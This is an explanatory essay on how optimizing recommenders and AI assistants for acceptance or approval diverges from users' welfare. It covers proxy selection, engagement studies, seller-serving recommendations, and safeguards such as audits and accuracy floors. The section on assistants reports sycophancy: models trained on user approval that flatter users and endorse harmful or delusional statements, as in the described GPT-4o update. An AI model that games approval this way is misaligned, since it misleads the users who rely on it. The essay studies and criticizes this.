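Penda could have increased the share of alerts that clinicians followed, without helping any patients, by dropping the alerts they tended to dispute. This can also happen unintentionally, because a system that learns only from acceptances will drift towards recommending whatever people accept, whether or not it helps them.

Economists call the general problem *Goodhart's law*. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularized the law as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Even if a proxy correlates with value across all the suggestions a recommender could make, it may be a poor guide to the value of the few that the recommender picks because they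 score highest on the proxy.

### How selection picks out appeal

Suppose the fitness app generates 1,000 plans and ranks them by predicted acceptance. Each plan's score is its value to users plus its appeal, meaning anything else that makes people accept it, such as a catchy name or a promise of quick results.

| Kind of plan | Number | Value | Appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 490 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
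| Good | 400 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Excellent | 100 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Gimmick | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Plans picked at random have an average value of 2.8. Picking from the top 510 by score raises the average to 4.5, and picking from the top 110 raises it to 6.4. But the ten highest-scoring plans are all gimmicks with a value of zero. The correlation between score and value across the whole pool is 0.90, which would have reassured a designer who checked it before launch.

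A weaker system that could choose from only 20 random plans would have done better, because there would be an 82% chance that none of them was a gimmick. The more options a system can search, and the better it predicts acceptance, the more likely it is to find the rare plans that users accept despite their low value.

Selection does not always end so badly. If value and appeal are independent and normally distributed, and appeal has twice the standard deviation of value, then value accounts on average for a fifth of each additional point of score. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans would be about 7.2 points above average, of which 1.4 would be value and 5.8 appeal. Choosing by value directly would have gained 3.2 points of value. The proxy still helps here, but the gain in value is far smaller than the gain in score. Whether a real system resembles this case or the gimmicks depends on its most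 extreme options, and we can learn little about those from data on ordinary suggestions.

### Clicks that hide how much people gain

Ranking by engagement can fail users even when they always choose what is best for them. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that shows a user two items on each visit. She picks the one she likes better or takes an *outside option*, such as reading a book, worth 0 on average. Engagement is the share of visits on which she picks an item, so it is an adoption rate.

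Suppose popular items are worth 1 unit to everybody. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few fans and −1 to everyone else, so their average value is zero. If one person in a hundred is a fan, a niche item is worth 99 units to each fan. Mood adds random variation to all these values.

If the platform shows two popular items, users pick one of them on 84.5% of visits. Replacing one with a niche item lowers the rate to 75.5% among non-fans and raises it to almost 100% among fans of the niche item. Since fans are rare, average engagement falls by nearly 9 percentage points. Average utility still rises by about 0.5 units, because each fan gains 97 units and everyone else loses less than half a unit. Engagement leaves out almost all of a fan's gain because her pick counts only once, no matter how much she enjoys the item.

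Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans of niche items are rare enough, a platform gets the most engagement by never showing those items. They compare this with a policy that shows one item of each kind until the user's choices suggest that she is not a fan. Those choices are quickly informative, because a fan would almost always pick the niche item, while only about 9% of other users would on a given visit. If the platform values each visit 99% as much as the one before, the second policy raises utility by 53.4% and lowers engagement by 0.12%. If the platform counts only the current visit, utility rises by 29.3% and engagement falls by 10.6%.

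The size of these gains depends on the assumption that fans value niche items more the rarer they are. In simulations with other distributions of taste, and with a platform that did not know the values in advance, engagement and utility conflicted only when few people liked niche items. When they did conflict, a patient platform could again gain a lot of utility while losing very little engagement.

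Field evidence from Twitter shows a smaller gap between engagement and what people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten most recent tweets from followed accounts and, through a browser extension, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

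When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets in the chronological list, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than the list's political tweets. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and made readers feel worse about those opponents. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the site, so it was a clear success when judged by usage.

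The participants were mostly young online workers, and the study covered two weeks. It still shows that people's choice of whom to follow can't alone explain the extra engagement, since both lists largely reflected that choice. But a stated preference isn't the same as welfare, and some people may be reluctant to admit they enjoy an angry argument.

### Recommendations that serve the seller

A shop's recommender may raise sales and profits while leaving its customers worse off. In *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) studied this with a telecommunications company that rents films for home viewing. In a six-month experiment with more than 600,000 households, the company randomized the price of each recommended film and its position on the television screen.

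Viewers were less sensitive to price when a film appeared towards the left of the screen, where they looked first. This lets the company charge more for films in the best positions. Suppose a film costs the company $2 per rental, and a 1% price rise reduces rentals by 3% in an ordinary position but by 2% in a prominent one. The most profitable price, by the standard formula, is $3 in the ordinary position and $4 in the prominent one. The company will want to give the best positions to the films whose profits rise most there, which may not be the films that viewers would benefit most from finding.

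Zhang and colleagues used the results to simulate several recommenders. *Consumer surplus*, the difference between the most people would pay and what they do pay, was 8.44% lower with the most profitable recommender than with the one best for consumers, and up to 28.7% lower for some sets of films. However, the most profitable recommender was no worse for consumers than several in common use. The price effect weakened during the experiment, apparently as viewers learned that a prominent film was not always a good one. The losses are simulated, and only the evidence on how people respond to price and position comes from randomization.

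In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev work out when a seller profits from recommending a product to people who should not buy it. In their model, flexible buyers all value the product equally. Picky buyers cannot tell before buying whether it will suit them, but the seller can tell from its data. In an invented example, the product costs $75 to supply and is worth $90 to each of 700 flexible buyers. It is worth $110 to half of the 300 picky buyers and $30 to the other half.

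| | Honest recommendations | Inflated recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $90 | $90 |
| Well-matched picky buyers | 150 | 150 |
| Badly matched picky buyers | 0 | 50 |
| All buyers | 850 | 900 |
| Seller's profit | $12,750 | $13,500 |
| Buyers' total gain | $3,000 | $0 |

With inflated recommendations, the seller earns $750 more, while the 50 badly matched buyers lose $60 each. Picky buyers still follow the advice, even if they know how often the seller inflates it, because a recommended product is worth exactly $90 to them on average. Everyone who receives a recommendation buys in both columns, so the adoption rate is 100% under either policy. Judging the policies by number of sales would favor the worse one.

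The seller inflates its recommendations because it must charge everyone the same price in its main shop. It could recommend honestly and charge $110, but then the flexible buyers would leave or buy through a less convenient channel without recommendations. If the inconvenience of that channel is equivalent to $10 for them, recommending honestly at $110 becomes more profitable once more than 57% of buyers are picky.

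This also explains Peitz and Sobolev's finding that a ban on inflated recommendations sometimes backfires. If 55% of the buyers in the example are picky, a seller under such a ban would switch to the $110 price and send the flexible buyers to the less convenient channel. Total gains to the seller and buyers would fall from $12,250 to $11,875. The model assumes that buyers know the seller's policy. If they wrongly trust the seller to be honest, it can inflate its recommendations more and leave them worse off on average.

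### Assistants that agree too much

An AI assistant can win more approval by agreeing with its users. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*, and the usual training methods can encourage it. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the assistant to give answers that this model predicts raters will prefer. They may also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

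Suppose users who are wrong about something give a thumbs-up to 60% of answers that correct them and 70% of answers that agree with them. An assistant that corrects them half the time gets 65% approval. Training that optimizes only for approval will push the assistant towards agreeing every time, which gets 70%. Corrections then disappear, even though users approved of most of them and only mildly preferred agreement.

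OpenAI released and then withdrew such a model. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and the new version endorsed harmful and delusional statements. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI restored an earlier version the following week. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

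OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its fuller account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, according to an OpenAI passage quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI.

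The tests before release did not prevent the mistake. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but the company decided to launch because the comparison was favourable. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is plausible but tentative, since the company has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the other changes. But the live comparison could not have detected a fault that users liked, because it measured whether they liked the model.

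Controlled experiments support this reading. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. The test cases included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

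They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either supported them or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version on scales from 1 to 7.

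| Participants' rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received flattering answers rated them more highly, trusted the model more and were more inclined to come back, but they were less willing to apologize or put things right. In the second experiment, some participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Those told it came from an AI system trusted it less, but the flattery influenced their judgement just as much.

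An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), includes the instructions for the two versions of the chatbot used in the live chats. One version treated the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other treated them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. There was no balanced version, so some of the preference for flattery may be a dislike of being condemned. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the live chats, and some participants may have been right to feel justified. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of distorted judgement, because outside readers had agreed on who was at fault. The experiments also measured people's intentions, but did not check whether they later apologized or used the chatbot again.

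### What adoption is good for

Adoption is still a useful measure. A suggestion that nobody follows adds nothing, however valuable it would have been, and a refusal may be the only sign that a designer has left something out of the measured objective. If the fitness app's designer ignored adoption and promoted whatever plan scored best on fitness, she would replace users' judgement about their own lives with hers.

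The model of popular and niche items shows how choices can help. The better policy learns who the fans are from what people pick, as an engagement-based system would, without ever measuring how much anyone enjoys an item. But it uses this information to find out what each person likes rather than to get a click on every recommendation.

High adoption can also reflect a real benefit to the people who rely on a recommender. Rafieian and Zuo, in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, used film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset, to compare simulated users who always follow recommendations with others who choose for themselves. The followers ended up with better films, even when the others knew their own tastes perfectly. This is because a person can see only some of a film's features before watching it, while the algorithm can learn about the rest from other viewers'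 ratings.

The followers learned less about their own tastes, however, and would have chosen worse films if the recommender had disappeared. They would then keep using it partly because it had left them less able to choose for themselves. Rafieian and Zuo found that withholding recommendations on a small random share of occasions let users learn almost as much as those who chose alone, and made their films only slightly worse. These were simulations built on real ratings, so they do not show how people would react to a service that sometimes withheld its advice.

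### Safeguards

Random withholding also creates the comparison group that the fitness app's designer needs to audit outcomes. Suppose the app has 100,000 users and she wants to check that offering plan B still adds 2.1 points. By the earlier calculation, she needs 356 users in each group, which together make up less than 1% of all users. She can measure fitness properly for that many people even if she relies on taps and completion records for everyone else.

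The audit has to cover the system's current suggestions. If she evaluated 50 plans drawn at random from the pool of 1,000, there would be a 60% chance that she would find no gimmicks and conclude that the score worked well. If she drew ten plans from those the app recommends, all ten would be gimmicks. She should also repeat the audit each time the system is retrained, because the new model's suggestions may win acceptance in new ways.

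Evidence that audits work comes mostly from cases where somebody happened to check. In the second Penda trial, for example, only patient follow-up showed that better notes had no clear benefit for patients. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require sycophancy tests before an assistant's release. Their own measurements show that such tests are feasible, but nobody has yet shown that requiring them would change what companies release.

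Delayed measures can capture disappointment that takes time to appear. They would show the novelty of LinkedIn's new algorithms wearing off, for example, or the woman who cannot stop watching videos giving up the app. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but that statement doesn't show whether the change helped.

Delaying the measurement does not help if it still measures adoption. Cheng's participants were more likely to say they would return to the flattering chatbot, so a company that rewarded return visits might reinforce sycophancy. It would learn more by asking users a month later whether they had made up with the other person. In Peitz and Sobolev's model, it is impossible to tell from sales whether recommendations are honest or inflated, but asking picky buyers after they had used the product would show that a quarter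 of them regretted the purchase.

Some direct evidence supports using surveys. Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 that the participant had rated. Compared with the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose, these contained less anger and less hostility towards political opponents, and left people happier.

However, the selection was less hostile mainly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. It also showed fewer tweets from political opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostile content fell sharply and the bias towards the reader's own side did not grow. Both results come from re-sorting a small set of tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen, so they are weak evidence of how a whole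 platform would change.

Survey answers are useful only if people can judge what the survey asks about. Twitter users could say whether they wanted more tweets of a certain kind. But people who talked to a flattering chatbot rated its answers highly, and many described it as objective or fair, so a satisfaction survey would have favoured the version that made them less willing to apologize. Asking whether the chatbot had helped them see the other person's point of view might have worked better, since the flattering replies mentioned that person less often.

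The last safeguard is to set a minimum level for the target, which works differently from giving the target more weight. Suppose an assistant can either correct a user or flatter him.

| | Accuracy | Approval | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Score with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting answer | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Flattering answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The correcting answer scores higher when accuracy has more weight. If the developer adds another approval signal and the weights shift to 0.4 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, the flattering answer scores higher, although nobody decided that accuracy mattered less. OpenAI thinks roughly this happened to its main reward signal. A minimum accuracy of 0.9 would rule out the flattering answer no matter how many approval signals the developer added.

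The argument for floors is stronger than the evidence for them. LinkedIn's homepage and Google's code completion both used similar constraints, but neither was a test of whether a floor stops a system from optimizing for acceptance. A floor also fails if a plan can meet it just by being appealing. If the fitness app estimated each plan's value from how much fitter users said they felt, a gimmick that flattered them about their progress could pass. The designer would have to set the floor on fitness as measured in the audited groups, and recommend unaudited plans only to the users testing them.
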